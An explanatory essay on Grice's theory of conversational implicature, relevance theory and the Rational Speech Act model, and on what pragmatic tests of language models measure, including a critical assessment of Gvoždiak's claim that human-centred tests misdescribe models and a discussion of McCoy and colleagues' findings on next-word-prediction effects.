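# Conversational cooperation in humans and language models, and what pragmatic tests measure

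## How listeners infer what is left unsaid, and how models are tested on it

Pragmatics is the study of how people use language in context, and in particular how they convey more than their words literally mean. Its central notion is implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without saying it and the listener infers. People convey and infer implicatures all day with little effort. Researchers use pragmatic tests to find out whether large language models (systems trained to predict text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) can do the same. These tests are sets of items that measure whether a person or model recovers or produces meaning beyond the literal. Most of them are based on theories of human conversation, and most of those theories go back to lectures that the British philosopher Paul Grice gave at Harvard in 1967.

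Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, a paper drawn from the lectures, describes a motorist, A, standing beside a car that plainly will not move. B walks up. A tells B that he is out of petrol, and B answers that there is a garage round the corner. B has not mentioned whether the garage is open or whether it sells petrol. A will nonetheless take B to mean that it is open and has petrol, or at least that it may. Spelled out, the reasoning that gets A there runs roughly as follows:

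1. B has told A that there is a garage round the corner. A knows what the words mean and which corner B has in mind.
2. A has no reason to think that B is refusing to help or has changed the subject.
3. If B thought the garage was shut, or had no petrol to sell, the remark would be of no use to someone in A's position. It would be irrelevant.
4. So B must think that the garage is open and has petrol, or think this possible.
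5. B knows that A can work this out, and has done nothing to stop A from doing so.
6. So B intends A to believe it, or is at least willing to let A believe it. B has implicated it.

Stranded motorists don't consciously go through six steps, and Grice accepts that a listener may grasp the implicature by intuition. But it counts as a conversational implicature only if someone could replace the intuition with an argument of this kind. When an implicature comes from the meaning of a particular word, as with "therefore" in "he is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave", Grice calls it conventional and sets it aside. Another mark of a conversational implicature is that the speaker can cancel it. In a version of the same exchange in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), B adds that he doesn't know whether the station is open, which removes the implicature without contradicting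 what he said before.

### The cooperative principle and the maxims

Steps 2 and 3 depend on an expectation about how people talk. Remarks in a conversation are normally connected. The participants recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction they all accept, and at any given point some remarks would be out of place. Under Grice's cooperative principle, which he draws from this, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that moment. The purpose may be definite, such as finding petrol, or loose, such as passing the time with a neighbour.

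Grice groups more specific expectations, the maxims, into four categories under the cooperative principle. He gives each category a parallel from outside conversation because he wants to treat talking as a special case of purposeful behaviour.

| Category | What a speaker should do | Parallel in a shared task |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more | A mechanic who needs four screws expects four from a helper, and neither two nor six |
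| Quality | Try to say what is true: nothing the speaker believes false, nothing without adequate evidence | A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt |
| Relation | Be relevant | A cook mixing ingredients does not expect a good book |
| Manner | Be clear: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly | A helper makes plain what he is contributing and gets on with it |

Grice offered this scheme tentatively. He suspected that relevance already covers the ban on saying too much, and he found relevance very hard to define. He also wondered whether truthfulness belongs on the list, since the other maxims seem to apply only if the listener assumes it, but he kept it because it produces implicatures much as the others do. He thought he had stated the maxims too narrowly, as if people talked only to exchange information, when they also talk to influence what others do.

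Speakers often fail to follow a maxim, and what the listener can infer depends on how they fail. A speaker may break a maxim without the listener noticing, which misleads the listener. If B mentions the garage knowing that it closed down last year, A assumes that B is following the maxims and walks round the corner, only to find it closed. A speaker may also break a maxim so openly that the listener is bound to notice, which Grice calls flouting. The listener then looks for a reading on which the speaker is still cooperating. In Grice's example, a tutor writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and praises only the pupil's English and his regular attendance at tutorials. The reader knows that the tutor could say more, because the man is his pupil, and that he is willing to take part, because he bothered to write. The letter makes sense only if the tutor thinks the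 pupil is no good at philosophy and would rather not put that on paper. Irony works in a similar way, as when a man whose friend has just betrayed him calls the friend "a fine friend" in front of people who know the story.

A speaker can also opt out, by saying that his lips are sealed, or find that two maxims conflict. For example, a man planning a holiday is asked where a friend lives and answers "somewhere in the South of France". His companion needs a more exact answer, but the obvious explanation is that he could give one only by guessing, so he implicates that he doesn't know the town. The petrol exchange involves none of this, and Grice lists it among the examples in which no maxim is broken. B's answer doesn't look odd, so a listener who searched for hidden meaning only after noticing a strange remark would miss what B implied.

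### What the listener has to assume

In Grice's account, a listener works out an implicature from five kinds of material: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to; the cooperative principle and its maxims; the context; background knowledge; and the fact, or supposed fact, that speaker and listener both have access to all of this and each assumes the other does. The last item lets the listener reason about what the speaker expects them to conclude.

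Shared information of this kind is usually called common ground, meaning what the parties to a conversation take for granted and take each other to take for granted. *Common Ground*, by the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), treats it as necessary for doing anything together. Two tennis players, for example, have to assume that they share the rules. It isn't enough for two people to know the same thing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates with two emails. Betty writes to Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she had written to them jointly, it would have been common ground between them. Theorists disagree about how many layers of belief common ground requires (each believes it, each believes that each believes it, and so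 on). Some stop after about three, and others let the series continue forever. In the roadside example, a couple of layers are enough, because B can see the dead car and A can see that B has seen it.

So "cooperation" covers several assumptions about the speaker, and it helps to separate them because a speaker may satisfy only some. In the petrol exchange, A assumes the following.

- *The speaker has a purpose.* B wants the remark to achieve something, and A can tell roughly what. If B were reading out the sights of the street to practise his English, the garage would tell A nothing about petrol.
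- *The speaker chooses sensibly among alternatives.* B mentioned the garage, and not the church beside it, because the garage serves the purpose better. Someone who picked true remarks about the neighbourhood at random might mention the garage whether it was open or shut.
- *The speaker believes what he says.* If B is lying about the garage, the rest of the reasoning starts from a falsehood.
- *Speaker and listener share common ground.* If B misheard A and thinks he needs a repair, the garage may well be open and have mechanics but no pumps.
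- *The speaker expects the listener to assume all this.* If B takes it that A will telephone ahead in any case, B may mention the garage without meaning to vouch for its being open.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry gives the example of a defendant whom the prosecutor asks whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery. He replies that he took his mother to the hospital that day. Everyone in court understands him to mean that he was not at the bank, although nobody need assume that he shares the court's interest in the truth, and the prosecutor may think he invented the hospital trip. He still has a purpose, chooses his words to serve it, and relies on his audience to infer the rest. The entry presents such cases as a difficulty for Grice, whose definition of conversational implicature requires a presumption that the speaker is cooperating. A defender of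 Grice could answer that the defendant must appear to be answering the question for the implicature to work. Even so, the case suggests that an implicature can work with much less than full cooperation.

### Why Grice thought cooperation rational

Grice's first explanation of why listeners presume this, which he calls dull, is that people do behave this way. They learned to as children and have kept the habit, and dropping it would take effort because telling the truth is easier than making up lies. He thought this answer was adequate as far as it went, but he also wanted to show that the practice is reasonable and that people should not give it up.

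For a while Grice tried to model conversational cooperation on a tacit contract. Two people mending a car together share an immediate aim, their contributions depend on each other, and neither may leave until both are ready to stop. Their ultimate aims may still conflict, since each may want the car running to drive off without the other. Grice gave the idea up because too many exchanges, such as quarrels and letters, don't fit it. He also felt that a speaker who rambles or talks obscurely lets down himself more than his audience.

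Grice's preferred argument starts from what people want out of conversation. Anyone who wants to exchange information, or to influence others and be influenced by them, has an interest in taking part in worthwhile conversations. Conversations are worthwhile only if people generally follow the cooperative principle and its maxims, so anyone with those goals has a reason to follow them. Grice said he was not certain this conclusion could be reached, and that he would first need a clearer idea of what relevance is.

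"Cooperation" here therefore does not require kindness or agreement. Davies (2000) argues that writers on conversation tend to confuse the technical term with the everyday one, and that rationality is the more central idea in Grice's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Grice similarly describes his maxims as what rational people would follow when they are communicating to reach a shared goal and both know that they are. On this reading, two people can cooperate in Grice's sense even if they dislike each other, and someone who rambles is not cooperating even if they mean well.

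Relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed in the 1980s, keeps the idea that listeners reason from expectations about speakers but replaces the maxims with a single expectation of relevance. In their technical sense, a remark is more relevant the more it improves the listener's knowledge and the less effort it takes to process. "You have the flu" is more relevant to a patient than "you are ill", because the patient learns more for about the same effort. According to the theory, every utterance carries a presumption that it is worth the listener's effort and is the most relevant one the speaker could have produced, given the speaker's abilities and preferences. The listener tries interpretations in order of ease and stops at the first that meets this expectation. In the roadside example, that would be the interpretation that the garage can sell A some petrol. The theory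 is a hypothesis about how human minds process information, whereas Grice worked with everyday ideas about reasons and intentions. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature object that nobody can measure relevance in this sense, because there is no agreed unit of mental effort and no way to count improvements in knowledge.

### From maxims to probabilities

Grice's maxims do not determine which alternatives a listener should consider, or how confident the listener should be in an inference, and this matters for anyone who wants to test his reasoning. A listener who hears "some athletes smoke" usually infers that not all of them do. The textbook explanation is that a speaker who knew that all athletes smoke would have said so, because "all" is more informative. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, "several" is also more informative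 than "some". Listeners don't take "some" to mean "not several", so the same argument gives a false result when the alternative is "several".

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model addresses both points by expressing the reasoning as probabilities. In the model, listeners reason about speakers who choose words to inform a listener. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe it as replacing the maxims with one version of the cooperative principle, stated in terms of what a speaker gains from each utterance. The basic model has three parts, which build on one another.

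At the bottom is a literal listener, who hears an utterance $u$ and rules out every state of the world $w$ in which it would be false:

$$P_{\mathrm{Lit}}(w \mid u) \propto T(u,w)\,P(w)$$

$T(u,w)$ is 1 if $u$ is true in $w$ and 0 if it is false. The prior, $P(w)$, is how likely the listener thought $w$ was before hearing anything. The sign $\propto$ means that the left-hand side equals the right-hand side after scaling, so that the values for all the options add up to one.

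Above the literal listener is a speaker, who knows the true state and prefers utterances that would lead that listener to it:

$$P_{S}(u \mid w) \propto \exp\{\alpha\,[\ln P_{\mathrm{Lit}}(w \mid u) - \mathrm{cost}(u)]\}$$

The logarithm measures how informative the utterance is, and the cost penalizes utterances that are long or hard to say. The speaker rationality parameter $\alpha$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the most informative message. When $\alpha$ is 0, the speaker chooses at random. When $\alpha$ is 1 and costs are equal, the speaker uses each message in proportion to its chance of leading the literal listener to the right answer. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the speaker comes closer to always picking the best message available.

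At the top is the pragmatic listener, who hears $u$ and works backwards, by Bayes' rule, to what such a speaker probably had in mind:

$$P_{L}(w \mid u) \propto P_{S}(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, matches these terms with Grice's categories. The literal listener's truth condition corresponds to quality, the informativeness term to quantity and to some extent relation, and the cost term to the part of manner that concerns brevity.

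The model can be illustrated with a reference game, a task in which a speaker sends a limited message and a listener works out which object the speaker means. Suppose the objects are a red square, a red circle and a blue triangle, and the speaker can send only "red" or "circle". The listener initially considers each object equally likely, and neither message takes any effort to send. This game has the same structure as an example in Goodman and Frank, where the objects are three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses and one with neither.

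The speaker says "red". The literal listener drops the triangle and splits the rest evenly, half for the square and half for the circle. The pragmatic listener goes further. A speaker who had the square in mind could only have said "red". A speaker with the circle in mind had a better option, since "circle" would have singled it out. For that speaker "red" has weight $(1/2)^\alpha$ and "circle" has weight 1, so the chance of hearing "red" is $1/(2^\alpha+1)$. Comparing the two possible speakers, the pragmatic listener gives the square a probability of

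$$\frac{2^\alpha+1}{2^\alpha+2}$$

| $\alpha$ | Chance that a speaker who means the circle says "red" | Listener's probability for the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random among true messages) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/17 | 17/18 |

Every row has the same words, objects and priors. The rows differ only in how rational the listener assumes the speaker to be, and this changes the listener's answer from a mild preference for the square to near certainty.

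In the top row, the listener thinks the speaker is choosing at random but still leans towards the square, because the speaker is choosing among *true* messages. Someone thinking of the square has only one of those and someone thinking of the circle has two, so "red" is twice as likely to come from the first. If the speaker didn't have to be truthful either, and said "red" or "circle" on the toss of a coin whatever the object, the message would carry no information and the probability of each object would go back to one in three. Truthfulness and sensible choice are listed as separate assumptions because each contributes separately to the inference.

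The listener's inference depends as much on the alternative messages as on the speaker's rationality. If a blue circle replaces the blue triangle, "circle" no longer singles out the red circle. A speaker who means the red circle then has no better message than "red", and the listener's probability for the square stays at 2/3 however large $\alpha$ becomes. Researchers building an RSA model must decide which messages the speaker could have sent, and Degen acknowledges that the framework is not itself a theory of alternatives. The problem with "several" therefore remains, but the modeller's choice of alternatives is now explicit and can be tested.

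The same model applies to "some" and "all". In Degen's version there are four cookies, Alex may have eaten any number of them, and the speaker can say that he ate none, some or all. With equal priors, a literal listener who hears "some" assigns a probability of one quarter to Alex's having eaten all four. A speaker with $\alpha$ at 1 who knew that he had eaten all four would say "all" four times out of five. The pragmatic listener takes this into account and lowers the probability of all four to one sixteenth. Grice's inference from "some" to "not all" therefore becomes a matter of degree and depends on background knowledge. If the listener is confident that Alex always finishes his food, "some" lowers the probability that he ate all four but may still leave it the most likely outcome.

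All five assumptions from the petrol exchange have a place in the model, although some are reduced. The purpose is fixed in advance as getting the listener to the right object. The parameter $\alpha$ represents sensible choice, the truth condition represents belief, and the objects, messages and word meanings that both sides treat as given represent common ground. The speaker's expectation that the listener will assume all this is reduced the most. Grice's speaker foresees the listener's inference and relies on it, while the speaker in the basic RSA model foresees only a listener who takes words literally. Modellers can add further layers of mutual reasoning, but the evidence on whether people use them is mixed.

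In the RSA model, "rational" describes what a listener assumes about speakers. Goodman and Frank treat how rational speakers really are as a separate question. They note that in the game with the faces, helpful speakers often say more than the model's speaker would, such as "glasses and no hat", perhaps because they don't trust the listener to draw the inference. The evidence is stronger for the listener's side of the model, which closely fits how people bet in simple reference games.

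### What a test item looks like

Researchers can easily turn reference games into tests. Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, survey such games for language systems and note that a system in the listener's role is easy to score, because it either picks the right object or doesn't. A system in the speaker's role is harder to score, because its message has to be one a person would understand, and automatic measures of text quality often can't show that. Pairing the system with human listeners is the most reliable method, but it is slow and hard to repeat under the same conditions, so researchers sometimes use a second model as the listener instead.

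The other common format is a multiple-choice question about a short story. The example below is invented, but it is based on an exchange in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature.

> Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party. Barb answers that she has to work. What does Barb mean?
>
> A. She is not going to the party.
> B. She has work to do, and she may or may not go to the party.
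> C. She is going to the party to work there.
> D. She does not know who Paul is.

Option A is the implicature and the correct answer. B is the literal meaning, C reuses words from the story in a way that doesn't fit, and D is simply wrong. A tester can ask the model to write a letter, or can take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The two methods do not always agree. The test score is the share of items the model answers correctly. Guessing would score 25% on average, and testers usually compare the model's score with that of people who answered the same questions. It also helps to look at the errors, since a model that keeps choosing B has a different problem from one whose mistakes are spread across the wrong options.

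A correct answer to this item alone is weak evidence that the model is using the context. "I have to work" is such a common way to decline an invitation that a model could learn the association without using Alan's question. Testers can check for this by adding variants. If Alan had asked Barb what she was doing today, the same reply would mean only that she was going to work. If Barb had added that she might be able to leave early, she would have cancelled the implicature, and B would be the right answer. Giving credit only when the model gets the original and its variants right provides stronger evidence that it is using the context.

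The answer key poses another difficulty, which the variants do not remove. A is correct only if Barb heard the question, is trying to answer it, believes that she has to work and expects Alan to see the connection. The story states none of this. Human readers assume it because they treat Barb like anyone they might talk to, and readers who do not assume it get the question wrong. The key thus comes from a human-centred theory, one that explains conversation in terms of human rationality, intentions or shared expectations. Gvoždiak, a critic of such tests, objects that such theories misdescribe language models.

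## The argument that human-centred tests misdescribe models

Vít Gvoždiak, a researcher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this objection at length in *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025). He argues conceptually, from other people's theories and experiments, and reports no experiment of his own. He does not number his premises, but his case against the tests is essentially as follows.

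1. Researchers score models on whether they recover the implicatures that theories in Grice's tradition predict, usually in comparison with people.
2. Those theories derive the implicatures from the rationality of human speakers and listeners who observe the cooperative principle.
3. Models may work on different assumptions from those that guide people in conversation.
4. So a score does not mean for a model what it means for a person.

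Step 4 concerns what we can infer from a score. Suppose a learner of English and a language model each get 45 out of 50 items like the one about Barb and the party. A teacher can expect the learner to catch hints at a real party, because people who get such items right generally do it in a way that also works on new remarks. If the model got its 45 in some other way, its score doesn't justify the same expectation. Psychologists would then say that the test lacks measurement invariance, meaning it doesn't measure the same thing in the same way in both groups.

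The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Gvoždiak hedges. He writes that the two sets of assumptions "may differ (or even *de facto* differ)", but in his conclusion he drops the "may". If the assumptions only might differ, then testers don't yet know what a model's score means and ought to find out. To show that the tests misdescribe models, he has to show that models do work on different assumptions and that the difference affects how they handle implied meaning.

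Steps 1 and 2 are roughly right, with two qualifications. First, Gvoždiak himself lists pragmatic tests that have little to do with implicature, such as recognising an apology, resolving an ambiguous word or keeping track of what has happened to the things a text mentions. Second, the right answer to an implicature item seldom depends on whether Grice was right. In *Conversational Implicatures*, Unger and Buschmeier (2025) discuss an exchange in which Peter offers Mary coffee and she replies that she doesn't want energising drinks at this time of day. They explain her refusal with relevance theory instead of maxims. Peter's question has already brought coffee to mind, so "coffee is an energising drink" is the premise he reaches most easily, and together with Mary's reply it answers his question. Grice's maxims would lead to the same interpretation. The answer key records how people understand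 Mary's reply, whichever theory explains it, so a mistake in the maxims would not by itself invalidate the test. Gvoždiak's objection would still extend to relevance theory, which is also a theory about human minds.

### Is probability the standard for a model's words?

To support step 3, Gvoždiak quotes the philosopher Emma Borg's remark that "the norm of LLM outputs is word occurrence probability, not truth". He argues that if this is right, any theory that relies on truth will give a biased picture of a model. Grice's theory relies on truth because it holds that listeners assume speakers believe what they say.

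"Norm" could mean two things here. It could mean probability, which is what training rewards. In the first and longest stage of training, a model predicts the next word of existing texts, and an automatic procedure adjusts it to give more probability to the word that actually came next. "Norm" could also mean the standard by which people judge a result, and by that standard someone who asks when the pharmacy closes and gets a plausible but wrong time has good reason to complain.

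Borg's remark is reasonable in the first sense, but Gvoždiak needs the stronger claim that a system rewarded for probable words makes no use of what speakers believe or intend, and that doesn't follow. Suppose that in a text Alan asks Barb about the party, she answers that she has to work, and the next line is Alan's. He is more likely to write "Shame, next time then" than "Great, see you there". A system that predicts his line well must respond in some way to what Barb implied. It might do so by representing what she intends, or because it was trained on thousands of similar exchanges, and the training objective is compatible with either.

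The remark also leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model on instructions, human preferences or rewards. Rewards can depend on whether an answer is correct, so truth can affect what the model learns. Gvoždiak accepts that post-training strongly affects how models handle pragmatic tasks. He cites Marta Andersson and Dan McIntyre, who found that ChatGPT-3.5 recognised conventional impoliteness fairly well but was less consistent when the offence was indirect or depended on the situation.

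### Traces of next-word prediction

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) provide the experimental support in *Embers of Autoregression*. They propose to understand a system by asking what problem shaped it. Clark's nutcracker, which buries thousands of seeds and must find them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies far less on buried food. By the same reasoning, language models should show the effects of being trained to predict the next word (autoregression), even when people use them for other tasks.

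McCoy and colleagues used eleven tasks to look for these marks in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the tasks have a simple procedure that works the same way whatever the words are. One was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Some of the encoded sentences were ordinary, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and others were improbable strings, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Anyone who knows the cipher can decode either kind by moving the letters back, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the improbable ones.

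| What varies | Task | GPT-4, more probable version | GPT-4, less probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the task is | Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game, by the usual rules or by a rare variant | 42% | 23% |
| How probable the correct output is | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| How probable the correct output is | Reversing a sequence of words | 97% | 53% |
| How probable the input is | Encoding into rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

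The errors often drift towards likely text. Given a rarer cipher that moves letters twelve places, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A model looks for the most probable output given the input, and

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

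In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor on the right should be enough to determine the answer. But a trained network estimates that factor imperfectly, which leaves several candidates. Its choice among them then depends on how likely each one is as a piece of text.

This is good evidence that training affects performance on tasks where one wouldn't expect it to. It is less direct evidence about implicature, because none of the eleven tasks involves implied meaning. The probability of a sentence is irrelevant to decoding a cipher, so any sensitivity to it shows up as error, but in conversation probability is often relevant. The pragmatic listener in an RSA model also multiplies by a prior, and it would interpret Barb less well if it ignored how likely she was to skip the party. A pragmatic test should look for a narrower mistake, in which a model favours a reading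 because it usually goes with those words, even though the story has ruled it out. For example, a model might go on answering that Barb isn't coming after she has said that she can leave work early.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports something similar for well-known puzzles rewritten to make the answer trivial. A puzzle of this type might ask how a farmer gets a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat that holds all of them. Models that solved the originals tended to fail the easy versions, and their errors suggested that they were relying on memory of the originals. They could still solve other problems that needed the same logic. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) also reports that eleven leading models of the time seldom adjusted their reasoning when a familiar puzzle changed slightly. These failures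 suggest that a model may have an ability but not use it when familiar wording triggers a stock answer, and a score on familiar items could hide this.

McCoy and colleagues limit their claims to what their data support. They argue that some tasks are harder for models than others, but deny that this makes the hard ones impossible. They didn't test people on the items, though they suspect that people would show most of the same effects to a lesser degree. For instance, people often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as saying that the daughter got the candle. The 2023 paper concludes that researchers should not evaluate language models as if they were human, and Gvoždiak takes up this conclusion. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), is milder. It calls tests inspired by human psychology valuable,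 though limited, and presents its own approach as a complement.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study on a preview version of o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. How common a task was had almost no effect on o1's scores until the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with the letter "i". It did affect how much o1 wrote while working. On acronyms, o1's accuracy was 100% with the first letters of words and 99.9% with the second letters, but it wrote far more for the second, rarer task. Output probability still clearly affected the scores. When decoding ciphers, o1 got 47% of the least probable sentences right and 92% of the most probable.

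McCoy and colleagues conclude that an analysis of this kind has to consider every type of training a system has had. This is a reason not to rely, as Gvoždiak does, on describing models as next-word predictors. Newer reasoning models have replaced o1, and these results don't show how much of the effect remains in them.

### Can a person and a model share a context?

Gvoždiak's last argument uses the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of context. For Stalnaker, a context is what the participants in a conversation take for granted, which is close to what Clark calls common ground. A context is defective when the two sides take different things for granted. Stalnaker holds that a defective context between people tends to correct itself. Gvoždiak claims that one between a person and a model cannot, even in principle, because the presuppositions available to the person are incommensurable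 with those available to the model.

Gvoždiak calls the result "context frustration": a user supplies more and more background and still feels misunderstood. Developers keep enlarging the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, and training on more text. But a model answers every kind of person in every kind of role, so the social settings that would normally fix what a remark means are mixed together, which researchers who study social media call context collapse. Many people who have written a long prompt will recognise the frustration, but Gvoždiak doesn't measure how often it occurs or whether it has become less common as models have improved.

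Gvoždiak's claim that convergence is impossible in principle needs more argument than he gives it. He cites John Searle's view that no finite set of propositions can represent a context, and infers that no amount of text could capture one. But people also communicate without giving each other complete lists of their assumptions. Searle's view is about what people can state in propositions, and Gvoždiak himself stresses that neural networks may not work with discrete symbols and explicit rules, so the view doesn't establish what a network can learn from text.

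An implicature also doesn't require the speakers' backgrounds to match completely. The motorist and the passer-by need to agree about the stranded car and what garages sell, but could disagree about nearly everything else. If a user writes "make the second one shorter" and the model shortens the wrong paragraph, the user can reply "I meant the one about costs", and the model can then shorten the right one, which resolves the mismatch for that exchange. It is plausible that people and models start from different backgrounds and that some mismatches persist. If so, repeated correction should fail to reduce some misunderstandings, and experimenters can look for those.

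### Whose rationality does a test item assume?

How much a model's own assumptions matter depends on whether it is interpreting a story about two people, being addressed by a person, or speaking. Gvoždiak observes that studies mostly test models as "addressees/interpreters" and less often as speakers. Combining the first two roles in this way hides a difference that matters for his argument.

In the item about the party, Alan and Barb are cooperating, and the model interprets their exchange. To answer correctly, the model has to track how people like Barb reply to invitations, but it does not have to cooperate with anyone itself. Similarly, a historian can work out from two courtiers' letters which compliments were meant as insults without sharing either courtier's purposes. The objection is weakest for this kind of item, because the characters are human and a theory of human rationality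 therefore suits it.

The argument still has some force. A model may pick the right option using a method that fails on unfamiliar cases. Every item also involves a second conversation, between the tester and the model. A tester who asks "What does Barb mean?" wants to know what Barb implied, rather than a paraphrase of her words, but doesn't say so. A model that chooses the literal option may have understood Barb and misunderstood the tester, and it would get the same score if it had misunderstood Barb.

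Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a long document and adds, "I have a meeting in ten minutes". She wants a short summary. In Grice's account, an addressee infers this by assuming that she mentioned the meeting for a reason. The theory may well fit her side of the exchange, since she is human, but she may not talk to a machine as she would to a colleague. A model that expected ordinary cooperation from her would then sometimes misinterpret her. A model that interprets its users correctly could therefore lose marks on a test whose answer key records what people mean when they talk to each other.

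The objection is strongest for text that a model produces. Suppose a coding assistant reports that some of the tests passed, and the programmer infers that some failed. If a colleague had written the report, Grice would explain the inference by what the colleague intended her to conclude. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intention that meaning requires, but allows that people can still form true beliefs from what models write. If that is right, the assistant has implicated nothing in Grice's sense. The programmer's inference may still be justified if the assistant reliably writes "all" when all the tests pass. Researchers can measure that regularity without deciding whether it reflects an intention, but they should then be careful about calling it an implicature.

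Sometimes it is unclear who is speaking. Gvoždiak describes loops in which a person writes a prompt, the model produces a draft, and the person edits the draft and uses it in a conversation with somebody else. A test that assigns one role to the model and the other to a human cannot account for such a message.

This is part of his wider complaint about "substitutionalism", the habit of letting one thing stand in for another without noticing. Researchers let one model stand for all models, and English for language in general. They also put models into the theory's roles for people, and then neglect the people. He cites Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, who found that speakers in YouTube videos had begun to use words typical of ChatGPT more often. If models are changing how people talk, they may also be changing the human baseline that testers compare them against.

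Gvoždiak criticises Emily Bender and Alexander Koller for illustrating a claim about language models in general with outputs from GPT-2, an early system. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Gvoždiak, who supports his own conclusions about language models in general with experimental results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### What a training objective leaves open

Much of the case for step 3 assumes that the way a system came about shows which assumptions it uses. Human evolution gives a reason to doubt this. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but nobody infers that the passer-by mentions the garage in order to reproduce. McCoy and colleagues state that their equation describes the problem a model has to solve, and that they don't claim the model computes its two factors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly presents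 their work as a computational-level analysis, which describes the problem a system solves and leaves open how the system solves it.

Next-word prediction might even teach a model something like the cooperative principle. Reto Gubelmann, whose work Gvoždiak discusses, argues that people follow pragmatic norms when they write, that these norms leave traces in the training text, and that models can in principle learn them. But a model might instead learn many separate pairings of remarks and interpretations. McCoy and colleagues suspect something similar happened with rot-13, where GPT-4 may have memorised the coded forms of words it had seen without learning the letter shift. We can't tell from the training objective which of these happened with implicature. Better evidence would come from test items with unusual wording, or from variants like the one in which Barb cancels the implicature.

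Reasoning that looks human doesn't establish that a model makes judgments the way people do. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compares how likely people and reasoning models judge various outcomes to be. Listeners need such judgments to decide what a speaker probably meant, though the study doesn't test implicature itself. The researchers read a sample of 100 chains of reasoning and found that models commonly considered alternative scenarios before settling on a number, much as a careful person might. Yet the models' judgments, even when pooled, matched people's less closely than people's judgments matched one another's. The written reasoning also may not reflect what produced the answer.

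### Would a probabilistic theory fit models better?

Gvoždiak proposes relying less on Grice and more on probabilistic pragmatics, particularly the RSA model. He likes that it treats interpretation as a matter of degree and makes testable predictions. It also covers more than implicature, since it can describe what "strong" or a colour word conveys in a given context. Finally, it describes speakers as optimising, which he thinks suits systems that are themselves products of optimisation.

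The last point relies on a loose resemblance. RSA and language models both use probabilities, but that doesn't make RSA a theory of language models. An RSA listener assigns probabilities to states of the world, given what somebody said, while a language model assigns them to the next word, given the words before it. The RSA speaker also chooses words for a listener, and nothing in next-word prediction corresponds to that listener.

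Gvoždiak's objections to Grice also apply to RSA. He grants that RSA rests on a cooperative and rationalist conception of communication, which is the assumption he finds too human in Grice. RSA also relies on truth, through its literal listener, so if Borg's remark disqualifies theories that depend on truth, it disqualifies RSA too.

A further criticism is that the literal listener has no place in Grice's account. As Unger and Buschmeier summarise it, speakers choose their words according to the maxims that rational listeners will expect them to follow, and listeners interpret those words by the maxims that rational speakers would follow. Each considers the other's reasoning, and no speaker addresses an imaginary listener who takes everything literally. For a follower of Grice, the literal listener is therefore a flaw in the RSA model. Gvoždiak wants to move away from Grice and might not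 mind, but he argues at length against treating language as a layer of literal meaning with pragmatics added on top, and the RSA model has that structure. Unger and Buschmeier instead set out to build a probabilistic version of relevance theory, which begins from a principle about human cognition, so expressing a theory in probabilities evidently does not make it less human-centred.

A defender of RSA does have a good reply about rationality. Grice has the listener presume cooperation, whereas researchers who use an RSA model can estimate alpha, the speaker rationality parameter, from behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. The reference game with the red square, the red circle and the blue triangle shows how. Suppose a language model hears "red" and gives the square a probability of $p$. Rearranging the formula for that game gives

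$$2^\alpha = \frac{2p-1}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is 9/10, alpha is 3, and the model is treating speakers as fairly reliable in choosing informative messages. If $p$ is 2/3, alpha is 0, and the model is treating speakers as choosing at random among true messages. The data can therefore count against the assumption that models treat speakers as rational, which would be an advantage over a test whose answer key depends on that assumption.

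However, a result of 9/10 in one game would not show whether a model was reasoning about an informative speaker or had a preference for squares. A model with alpha at 0 could also reach 9/10 if it began by treating the square as four and a half times as likely as the red circle. The variant with a blue circle in place of the triangle, where alpha makes no difference, separates the two explanations. A model that was reasoning about an informative speaker and had no preference for squares should drop to 2/3, while one with the preference should stay at 9/10.

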